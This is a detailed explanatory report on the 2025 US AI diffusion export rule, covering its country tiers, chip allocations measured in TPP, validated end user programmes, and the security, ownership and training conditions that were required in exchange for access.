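# The 2025 AI diffusion rule: tiered access to AI chips as payment for security conditions

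## Background: AI chips, export licences and the January 2025 rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI diffusion rule, was a United States regulation on the export of advanced AI chips and the most capable closed AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could keep buying chips almost freely. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries could buy limited amounts, and companies and governments that accepted security conditions could buy more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November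 2026.

States negotiating limits on AI need something to offer one another. Access to chips is an obvious candidate, because advanced AI depends on them and a few countries control the supply. The diffusion rule put such an offer into law, with specific quantities and conditions, so it is a concrete case for studying whether a state can secure a promise by easing an export control.

### Why AI takes so many chips

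The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, and each round of adjustment requires arithmetic on a lot of data. Chips such as Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) built for data centres, suit this work because they do many multiplications at once.

BIS controlled closed models if their training took 10^26 operations or more. It reasoned that the amount of computation used in training is a fair proxy for what a model can do, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). No existing model met the threshold when the rule came out, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), a think-tank commentary from the day of the announcement. An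 H100 chip performs just under 10^15 operations a second at its peak 16-bit speed, so a single chip would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, while 20,000 chips running at 40% of peak would need about five months. The chips also have to exchange results constantly during training, so developers wire them together into clusters inside data centres.

Running a trained model also requires chips. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular service answers millions of people at once, so its operator needs enough chips to serve them all. These chips can be far from the user. A company in Shanghai can rent computing power from a data centre in another country without any chip crossing the Chinese border, and US officials grew more concerned about this with each round of controls.

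Chips are easier for a regulator to control than model weights, because chips have to be physically shipped and weights are data. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS considered the risk of evasion greater for weights, since anyone who copies them can send them anywhere in the world instantly. The diffusion rule covered both chips and weights, but it excluded open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

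### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, sets out the legal basis for export controls in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and the President does so mainly through the Department of Commerce. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code: 3A090 for advanced AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them and, under the diffusion rule, 4E091 for controlled model weights. Commerce can require the seller of any listed item to obtain an export licence before the item moves. The requirement can also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between users within one foreign country.

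A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets a seller who meets its terms ship without applying for a licence. The diffusion rule had exceptions for buyers from the allied countries, for small orders and for the manufacturing supply chain, and these came with conditions. Under the exception for allies, for example, the buyer first had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to companies based outside the allied countries without BIS's permission. A validated end user is a customer that BIS has vetted once and that can then receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

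Whether a seller needs a licence depends largely on the destination, which BIS sorts into lettered country groups. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Groups D:1 and D:4 hold countries that raise other security concerns, while A:5 and A:6 hold allies and partners. A country can be in more than one group. The diffusion rule defined its top tier with a new, shorter list of eighteen countries instead of the existing allied groups, so a country could count as a US ally under the old scheme and still be left out of the top tier.

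Officials decide each licence application under a stated default. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review has no stated leaning. BIS can change the default without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but sellers still had to apply. Because a government can ease an export control by degrees, a statement that it has "lifted" one may refer to any of several changes.

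In 2023, BIS began requiring licences for chip exports to a number of countries, with a presumption that it would grant them. It did this to gather information, since each application shows officials who is buying what and where the chips are supposed to go.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them, and many never enter the United States. The US government claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to products made abroad using certain American technology.

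The diffusion rule set two tests for foreign-made items, according to the copy of the regulation in the policy archive AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Under the first, the product had to be an advanced chip or related item on the control list, and it had to be either the direct product of listed US technology or software, or the output of a plant whose essential equipment was itself such a product. Nearly all advanced chips pass this test, because chip designers use American software and chip factories use American machines or machines that depend on American technology. The second test concerned the destination, which could be "any location worldwide". The original controls of 2022 had targeted chips bound for China. From 2025 the controls covered a chip going from Taiwan to Brazil or Poland, and BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of the rule, as the law firm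 Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Gibson Dunn argue that BIS's use of foreign direct product rules has outpaced its ability to enforce them outside the United States. They make this argument about a second rule of this type, which claimed authority over closed model weights trained anywhere in the world on controlled chips. It is convincing there, because a foreign developer might not even know of the claim. Enforcement is easier for chips, which come from a handful of factories that cannot readily do without American tools and so have strong reason to comply.

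### TPP, the unit of account

To ration chips, BIS needed a way to add up different models of chip. It used total processing performance (TPP), a measure it had introduced in October 2023 in the rule published as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The definition is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Data sheets normally count one multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP comes to the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers that is about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast and the result is the same. If a chip gives different products at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

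The strictest part of the control covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. BIS also uses a measure called "performance density", which relates a chip's TPP to its physical size, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. This measure stops manufacturers from avoiding the TPP threshold by selling several small, dense chips instead of one large one.

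For a shipment, the exporter adds up the TPP of every chip in it. The diffusion rule's exception for small orders allowed a customer 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. Because TPP measures arithmetic, a buyer who chooses newer, faster chips reaches a limit with fewer of them. TPP is a usable unit but a rough guide to what a particular data centre can do, because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster trains a model. BIS still uses it in the November 2026 regulation, under which controls on remote access begin at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster.

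### From the 2022 controls to the diffusion rule

BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Under *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), sellers would need licences to send China advanced chips, goods for supercomputers and much of the equipment for making chips. A year later, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced revised technical thresholds and measures against evasion. Companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries now needed a licence wherever in the world they bought chips, as did buyers in other countries, including some in the Middle East, through which chips might be diverted. On 30 September 2024, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) announced that BIS was opening the validated end user programme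 to data centres. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would vet each operator.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, bargaining over licences one at a time led officials to move from these measures to a worldwide scheme. The best-known case was G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that wanted Nvidia chips. After months of talks, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and the US government granted licences. The Biden administration regarded this as a success, but the process was slow and most of those involved found it frustrating. Officials wanted standard terms that any country or company could read in advance and decide whether to meet.

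### What the rule was meant to do

The government explained its aims in several documents published together. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as wanting "frontier AI training infrastructure" to remain in the United States and closely allied countries while American AI spread around the world. A White House fact sheet stated the commercial aim more bluntly, saying that the country should not "offshore" the technology and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

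The other main aim was to stop diversion of chips to China. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power in data centres abroad, and smuggling was also a concern. The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), bases these concerns on assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also describes large benefits to health, education and food supply when "validated entities" use the models under secure conditions.

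These aims conflict, because American firms must sell a great deal of technology abroad for the world to run on it, but must not sell too much to any one place if frontier training is to stay in the United States. The rule addressed this by making access conditional. BIS said openly that those willing to accept certain safety and security measures would receive models and large clusters of chips. The Carnegie Endowment commentary described the same exchange more bluntly, as using AI exports as leverage for geopolitical and technological concessions.

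### Four dates

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which lets an agency make a regulation binding before collecting comments. The rule formally took effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and some security requirements for storing model weights would not apply until January 2026. However, companies could use certain exceptions and authorisations from the day of publication, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

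On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", and it promised a replacement.

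The press release did not repeal the diffusion rule, however. On 12 May 2026 GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. On 19 November 2026 BIS published a regulation on remote access to chips that also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

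## The three tiers and how much computing power each could buy

The word "tier" appears nowhere in the regulation. Tier 1 is commentators' name for a list of destinations in a new supplement to the export regulations. Tier 3 is their name for Macau together with country group D:5, the US arms-embargoed countries. Tier 2 has no list at all. It is every country left over, about 150 of them according to the think tank Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion* (2025) gives the membership in full:

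| Tier | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and Canada; the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain; Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; Australia and New Zealand |
| 2 | Every country not in tier 1 or tier 3 |
| 3 | Macau, plus Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe |

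Other law firms' summaries sometimes omit a country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* leaves France out of tier 1, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* leaves Burma out of tier 3.

Tier 2 was a mixed group. It included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen, as the think tank CSIS notes in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states were also in it. The rule gave these countries several ways to obtain more chips but no way to reach tier 1, according to *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), an analysis from the research firm Rhodium Group.

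A buyer's treatment depended on its headquarters as well as its location. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counted as a tier 3 buyer. A Brazilian bank with a data centre in Frankfurt could not use the exception for tier 1 buyers, because the exception required both the buyer and its ultimate parent company to be headquartered in tier 1.

### Tier 1, tier 3 and the chips that counted

Companies from tier 1 could buy unlimited chips for use inside tier 1 without a licence. They needed only the one-time certification about passing chips on. The seller had to send that certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s).

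The rule changed nothing of substance for tier 3. BIS kept its presumption of denial for advanced chips, and tier 3 buyers could not use any of the routes described below.

All the quantities in the rule refer to chips above the control threshold, which included chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Weaker chips did not count towards any country's allocation, and Goujon and colleagues give Nvidia's H20 as an example. An older exception also allowed powerful chips to go to tier 2 without a licence if their makers had neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. The limits therefore did not restrict imports of ordinary computers.

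### Small orders

Any buyer outside tier 3 could use the exception for small orders to buy up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year. These chips did not count against the allocation of the buyer's country. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall under this limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

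The regulation treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a conglomerate could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

A country could have any number of small buyers. Thirty unrelated buyers, each ordering the maximum, would receive 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country's whole allocation for three years. BIS could tolerate this because the chips would sit in thirty separate places. One buyer's 1,700 H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, would need nearly five years to perform the 10^26 operations at which BIS began to control a model. All thirty buyers' chips in one cluster, running at the same rate, would need about two months. The limits on larger orders were meant to control such clusters.

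### The country allocation

For a larger order in tier 2, the seller needed a licence unless the buyer had validated status. BIS would presume approval until the licences for that country added up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Above that total, the regulation set a "policy of denial", which Perkins Coie takes to mean that BIS would refuse outright. As written, this was stricter than the rule for tier 3, where an applicant could try to overcome a presumption of denial.

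CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion and compares them with the 25,000 or so older and slower A100 chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. In a single cluster at 40% of peak speed, the H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. But the allocation had to serve all of a country's buyers that lacked validated status and wanted more than a small order, including government agencies, banks and local cloud companies. It was also the same for every country. ArentFox Schiff observes that India and the Solomon Islands would get equal amounts, and predicts a "compliance nightmare".

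The 50,000 chips were a total for 2025 through 2027, though press reports often mistakenly described them as an annual quota, which would make 150,000 over three years. The regulation sets 790 million TPP "for the period from 2025 to 2027" and describes it as "permitted cumulative installed base", rather than new capacity added each year. The same wording was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, in June 2026. A country that used up its allocation in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more, as CSIS also explains.

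The mistake is easy to make because the small-order limit was annual and BIS planned to review allocations every year after 2027. *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, makes a related error when it describes the country allocation as rising every quarter. The regulation has a quarterly schedule only for approved companies.

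BIS would count the licences it had granted since the start of 2025 against a country's allocation. Chips that had arrived earlier did not count, so a country that had bought heavily in 2024 kept that advantage. The rule did not divide the allocation among buyers, so in practice it would have gone to the first to apply. To stop companies from reserving capacity they did not need, BIS required a purchase order with each application and would generally license no more than the quantity on it. Licences for these chips would normally last one year instead of the usual four.

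A government could raise its country's allocation by giving the United States assurances about protecting the technology. If US officials accepted them, BIS would add the country to a second list in the same supplement and could increase its allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s. The regulation says that allocations "may be increased", so a government that gave assurances was not legally entitled to any particular increase. No country was on the list when BIS published the rule.

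### National validated end users

Companies that BIS had vetted could buy much larger quantities. A national validated end user (NVEU) could be based anywhere outside tier 3, and its approval covered one country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of G42, an Emirati company that had been through long licence talks before the rule, and Goujon and colleagues also named Singapore's Singtel.

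Each NVEU had its own allowance in each country where BIS approved it, and the allowance grew over time. AGORA's copy of the regulation gives the amounts in TPP:

| Period | Allowance per company per country (TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
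| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Every figure in the TPP column is an exact multiple of 15,825, so BIS evidently planned the schedule in round numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP. The allowance rises by 20,000 chips a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter until it levels off in 2027. Each figure is the total a company could have installed at the time, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter, not 120,000. Chips that a company lost, resold or moved elsewhere stopped counting toward its total, but the country allocation had no such provision.

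A single NVEU could end up with more than six times the basic allocation of the country it operated in. According to Arnold & Porter, the amounts were meant to let these companies train powerful models while staying one generation behind the most advanced ones.

Covington notes that one country could have several NVEUs, each with its own full allowance. The rule did not cap their number, so the total computing power a country's approved companies could buy had no fixed limit. In practice, BIS controlled the total by deciding which companies to approve.

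It is less clear whether a tier 2 company could become an NVEU without its government's help. Under one passage, US officials "may" seek assurances from the government before approving the company. Under another, a company based in tier 2 is eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States. CSIS describes applicants as "strongly encouraged" to obtain the assurances first. A company planning a billion-dollar data centre would have been unwise to assume it could qualify without its government's help.

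### Universal validated end users

A universal validated end user (UVEU) had to come from tier 1. This status suited the large American cloud companies, which build data centres in dozens of countries. After one approval, a UVEU could install chips anywhere outside tier 3, though it had to tell BIS about each new location 180 days before shipping chips there.

The rule set no fixed quantity for a UVEU. It limited the proportions in which the company could spread its computing power:

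- at most 25% outside tier 1;
- at most 7% in any one country outside tier 1;
- for US companies, at most 50% outside the United States.

The percentages apply to the combined TPP of all the controlled chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own. For example, a US cloud company that owns the equivalent of 2 million H100s must keep at least 1 million in the United States. It may put up to 500,000 in tier 2, but no more than 140,000 in any one tier 2 country. To use its full 25%, it has to put chips in at least four tier 2 countries, since three at 7% each make only 21%.

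For the industry as a whole, these limits were close to existing practice. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, more than half of AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and more than three quarters was in tier 1. The limits were harder to meet for companies with one very large foreign project. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to take the company over the 7% limit.

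Only very large companies could put many chips in one country under the 7% limit. A UVEU had to own about 714,000 H100s before 7% of them exceeded the 50,000 in the basic country allocation, and about 4.6 million before 7% exceeded an NVEU's allowance for 2027. Companies from tier 1 could also apply for NVEU status. A small American cloud company that wanted one big site in Malaysia would have done better to apply as an NVEU there, though it would have needed a separate approval for each further country.

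### Local chips and foreign chips

Which limit applied depended on who owned the chips. Suppose a data centre in Indonesia holds 10,000 H100s. If an Indonesian bank without validated status owns them, they count against Indonesia's allocation. If an Indonesian NVEU owns them, they count against that company's allowance. If an American UVEU owns them, they count towards the 7% of its computing power that it may place in Indonesia, and do not reduce Indonesia's allocation.

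BIS explained the accounting with an imaginary company, ABC. Until ABC is validated, any chips it receives under licence count against the host country's allocation. Once BIS approves it as an NVEU, they count against its own allowance instead. The explanation does not depend on where ABC comes from, so by this account an American company building in Indonesia without validated status would have competed with Indonesian buyers for the same 50,000 chips.

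A country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much its own companies control, because foreign cloud companies could build well beyond the national allocation. Goujon and colleagues describe partnership with a vetted cloud company as a way for tier 2 countries to get around their cap. Local customers could rent that capacity, and the rule expressly allowed them to run existing AI models on it. But the foreign company would own the chips, set the prices and decide whether to expand or leave. It would also have to report its installations to BIS. Brookings objects that the US government would create an artificial scarcity in tier 2 and then choose a few American companies to ration the supply.

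That objection is strongest for a country with no NVEU of its own, because its companies would have had to share one allocation and rent any other computing power they needed. A foreign data centre would have been a poor substitute for a government that wanted locally owned chips for secrecy or to build up a domestic industry. It would have made little difference to a hospital that only needed to run a model.

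### What a cooperating state could gain

Suppose two tier 2 states start from the same position. One offers the United States nothing. The other gives assurances that earn it the full doubling of its allocation, and BIS approves two NVEUs to operate there. In 2027 the cooperating state can have

1.58 billion + (2 × 5.064 billion) = 11.708 billion TPP,

which is about 740,000 H100s. The comparison in H100s looks like this:

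| Source of chips | State that offers nothing | Cooperating state |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Two NVEUs | 0 | 640,000 |
| Total by 2027 | 50,000 | 740,000 |

The cooperating state could have almost fifteen times as many chips. Its advantage grows with the NVEU schedule. If both companies were approved early enough, the state could have about 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 640,000 a year later.

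Only 50,000 of the 690,000 additional chips come from the doubled allocation, which was the reward the White House advertised to governments. The rest come from the two companies' allowances. If a tier 2 company could become an NVEU only with its government's cooperation, the government's assurances could bring in far more chips than the doubling alone, because they also made the company allowances possible. The zero in the table assumes that this cooperation was required. If BIS had been willing to approve companies without an arrangement between governments, the state that offered nothing could have had more chips.

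Several kinds of chips fall outside both totals. Each state could also receive small orders of up to 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, plus whatever chips UVEUs chose to install there. The American company with 2 million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in either state. Chips that a factory needed for development or production, or that a warehouse was holding for shipment, came under a separate exception and did not count either. The state that offered nothing might therefore have held far more than 50,000 advanced chips, most of them foreign-owned.

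These totals are limits on purchases, which the state or its companies would have had to fund. At CSIS's price of about $25,000 a chip, 740,000 H100s would cost $18.5 billion, not including buildings and electricity.

### Why a fixed allocation buys fewer chips each year

CSIS calculated how many newer chips the rule's fixed TPP limits would allow, using two Nvidia products that were due to replace the H100 in 2025. An allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. The small-order limit of 1,700 H100s would cover about 450 GB300s, and an NVEU's final allowance of 320,000 H100s would cover about 84,400 GB300s.

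The same total TPP allows 50,000 H100s but only 13,200 of the newer GB300s. CSIS describes this as a shrinking cap, but a tier 2 country that bought the newer chips would not end up with less computing power. It would fall behind tier 1, where buyers could multiply their computing power by replacing their old chips with the same number of faster ones.

CSIS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a chip on sale at the end of 2027 would be about three times as fast as one from the start of 2025, so the allocation would cover about a third as many chips.

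BIS counts a chip's highest TPP result across number formats, which could make matters worse for some buyers. A chip that is exceptionally fast with very short numbers uses up the allocation at that rate, even if its owner trains models with longer numbers, which the chip processes more slowly.

NVEUs had some protection from this because their allowance grew eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2027, much faster than chips were improving. The basic country allocation did not grow in those years, and BIS declined to set amounts beyond 2027, citing changing security needs and changes in the industry. UVEUs were fully protected because their limits were percentages, which do not depend on chip speed. A cloud company that replaced all its chips with ones four times as fast could run four times as much computing power in each tier 2 country. In a country with no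 NVEU, foreign cloud companies would therefore have held a growing share of the computing power for as long as the country's allocation stayed fixed.

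## What companies and governments had to accept in return

To gain validated status and the large chip allowances that came with it, a company had to certify that it would follow Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. The supplement has nineteen numbered paragraphs in AGORA's copy, and many of them also bind the company's parents and subsidiaries. A company using the small-order exception only had to sign a short statement that it had not reached the annual limit and would not pass the chips to prohibited users. Governments also had to make commitments, but BIS specified almost nothing about their content.

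BIS also accepted some limits on its discretion. It was to decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days "as appropriate", and it could not make a UVEU's approval depend on anything outside the supplement. But it could add requirements for NVEU applicants, depending on the country and the risks it saw there. A tier 2 company could apply only as an NVEU, so it could not learn all the conditions for approval by reading the rule, although officials had wanted published terms for that purpose.

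### Security of buildings, staff and networks

The security conditions were the most specific. A data centre had to meet the standards of FedRAMP High, the level at which the US government approves cloud services for its most sensitive unclassified data, plus nine further controls from the same federal catalogue. An outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The assessor had to be accredited by the FedRAMP office and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level, so a local auditor without these US credentials did not qualify.

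The physical requirements included server areas without windows and either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Hardware and software had to detect tampering. While chips were in transit, the company had to keep a documented chain of custody and report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days.

The company also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of its chips. BIS did not say who might seize them, but the host government is usually best able to seize a data centre, so a local company could have to promise to guard against its own government.

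An NVEU applicant had to explain how it would verify that chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times", the delay before a machine responds to a signal from a nearby secure server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds, the time for a round trip, is at most about 200 kilometres from the server. In a small country, a chip that close could still be across the border.

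The company could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a tier 3 country. People who had worked for private companies from those countries needed extra vetting, but BIS did not bar them outright. The company also needed a programme to detect insider threats.

The strictest cybersecurity terms protected controlled model weights. The company had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any interface connected to them. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, that interface had to be a narrow, well-defined one, such as a service that takes questions and returns answers. Copying one terabyte of weights in six months, for example, takes a steady 63 kilobytes or so a second. One person's chat produces text far more slowly, but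 a service with thousands of simultaneous users exceeds that rate, so nearly every commercial service would have needed the narrow interface.

Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the conditions on baseline security, AI cybersecurity and personnel. These conditions would have been expensive, but a company could meet most of them without a change in its business partners or its country's foreign policy. An assessor could also check them against a written standard. Most of the conditions on China would have required such changes, and an assessor could not have checked them against a written standard.

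### Chinese equipment, investment and ownership

A validated company had to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips and advanced networking equipment made by companies from tier 3. It had to do the same for equipment and services on the Federal Communications Commission's list of security threats, which includes Huawei and ZTE products. Chinese chips below the control threshold did not count as advanced.

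It is unclear how much equipment companies had to remove. The paragraph on foreign technology defines the company to include its parents and subsidiaries, so a telecoms group that wanted NVEU status for its data-centre business might have had to replace Huawei equipment in its phone network as well. But the application form required only a plan to "limit" such equipment in "the data-center environment and supply chain". The broader requirement could have cost a national operator such as Singtel billions of dollars more.

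The same paragraph required validated companies, including foreign ones, to follow American rules on investment in China. Under these Treasury rules, which took effect in January 2025, Americans may not make certain investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI, and must notify the government of others. An Indian conglomerate with an approved data centre would have had to apply the rules throughout the group and send its notices to BIS instead of the Treasury.

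Validated companies also could not have ties, including research agreements, to "military end users" or military-intelligence users. They had to notify the US government of joint ventures and other cooperation with any tier 3 company, but a commercial joint venture with a Chinese company did not automatically disqualify them.

BIS also examined companies' ownership for links with tier 3, using a test for foreign control borrowed from the manual for American contractors that handle classified information. A company had to report every shareholding by a tier 3 investor and every loan from one. Holdings below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, were exempt, but only if the company's shares traded mainly on an exchange in a tier 1 country. As written, the rule would have required a company listed in Mumbai to report even a single share held by a Chinese investor.

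G42 had accepted much of this before the rule existed, when it sold its Chinese holdings and removed its Huawei equipment. The supplement turned those concessions into general terms. They were probably the hardest terms for companies in countries that trade heavily with both the United States and China, since a company that cut its Chinese ties would have trouble restoring them if American chips later stopped coming.

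### Human rights limits

An applicant needed a credible plan for respecting human rights, or a record of doing so. Once approved, it had to ensure that nobody used its controlled chips for activities that enable human rights abuses or the repression of democracy. BIS gave censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, and abusive collection of genetic data as examples. BIS could also tell a company that a particular military or intelligence body was off limits, even one outside tier 3.

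BIS placed this duty on the companies that own the chips, although governments carry out much of the world's censorship and surveillance. If its country's interior ministry had wanted to use its chips to analyse dissidents' messages, a data-centre operator would have had to refuse or risk losing its chip supply. The supplement does not define "arbitrary" surveillance or set out a procedure for deciding whether an abuse has occurred. BIS would therefore have had wide discretion, and could have enforced the condition against companies from unfriendly states while overlooking violations by those from friendly ones.

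### Chip counts, inspections and revocation

Validated companies had to file two sets of reports. On 15 January and 15 July, they had to list the controlled chips they had received and when each shipment arrived. On 1 February and 1 August, they had to report, for each facility, how many chips they, their parents and their subsidiaries had bought, moved, installed or lost. Read literally, one clause on installed chips covers only data centres in tier 1, which would leave out the sites that most concerned BIS. This looks like a drafting error, and another clause in the same paragraph requires a breakdown of computing power everywhere outside tier 3.

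NVEUs, unlike UVEUs, also had to give BIS a list of their current customers twice a year. So a bank in Jakarta that chose a local NVEU over an American cloud company would have appeared on a list at the US Commerce Department.

All validated companies had to keep records for five years, cooperate with audits, allow on-site reviews and report their own failures to comply. If they broke the terms, BIS could revoke their status in one country or worldwide and deny them further chips. American officials usually need a host government's cooperation to inspect a site abroad, so BIS had reason to want commitments from governments as well.

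Revocation would have cut off future shipments but not recovered chips that a company had already installed, so the threat was strongest while an NVEU's allowance was growing each quarter. Once a company had bought its full allowance for 2027, it had less to lose, though it would still have wanted to replace its chips as newer ones came out.

### Limits on frontier training

Paragraph 7 comes closest to a promise not to develop frontier AI. A validated company could not, without BIS's permission, train a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside tier 1. It also could not rent chips to a company based outside tier 1 for that purpose. The ban covered parents and subsidiaries.

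An NVEU would have had enough chips to break this promise quickly. With its full 2027 allowance of 320,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, it could have reached the 10^26 threshold in about nine days. Compliance therefore depended on the company's conduct and on BIS's ability to detect a violation. The six-monthly reports recorded chips and customers, and would not by themselves have revealed a nine-day training run. But the supplement also required usage logs, which an auditor who already suspected a violation could have examined.

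Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Companies could do this in tier 2 with up to 25% of the operations used in the model's original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25. Paragraph 7 does not make clear whether several rounds of fine-tuning count together. The limit was generous for adapting a model to a local language or to hospital records, but a developer whose later stages of training took as much computation as the first could not have moved those stages to tier 2.

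BIS did not restrict the use of finished models. Companies could offer access to a model through an online interface and rent out chips for running models. BIS added that it would prohibit these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. This was perhaps the supplement's most valuable commitment to tier 2 customers, because cutting off their access would have required domestic restrictions that American companies would have fought.

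The training limits also applied to buyers without validated status. A tier 1 company using the exception for allies had to certify that it would not rent its chips to companies from outside tier 1 for training controlled models. BIS warned cloud providers, including those in the United States, that a customer from outside tier 1 seeking to train such a model was a "red flag", and that they should ask whether it planned to export the finished model.

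Paragraph 7 bound validated companies, but the small-order exception and the general licensing policy for tier 2 had no equivalent clause. BIS could have written one into individual licences. A company that trained a controlled model on its own chips in its own country and kept the weights to itself might not have needed a licence, because it would not have exported or transferred the weights, and the rule did not require its government to stop it.

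The promise was narrower than a state's commitment to stay out of frontier development, because individual companies would have made it. It would have lasted only as long as they wanted validated status, and BIS could have released them from it. No clause in the regulation would have obliged a tier 2 government with a doubled allocation to keep its own laboratories from training a frontier model.

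### Who could hold controlled weights

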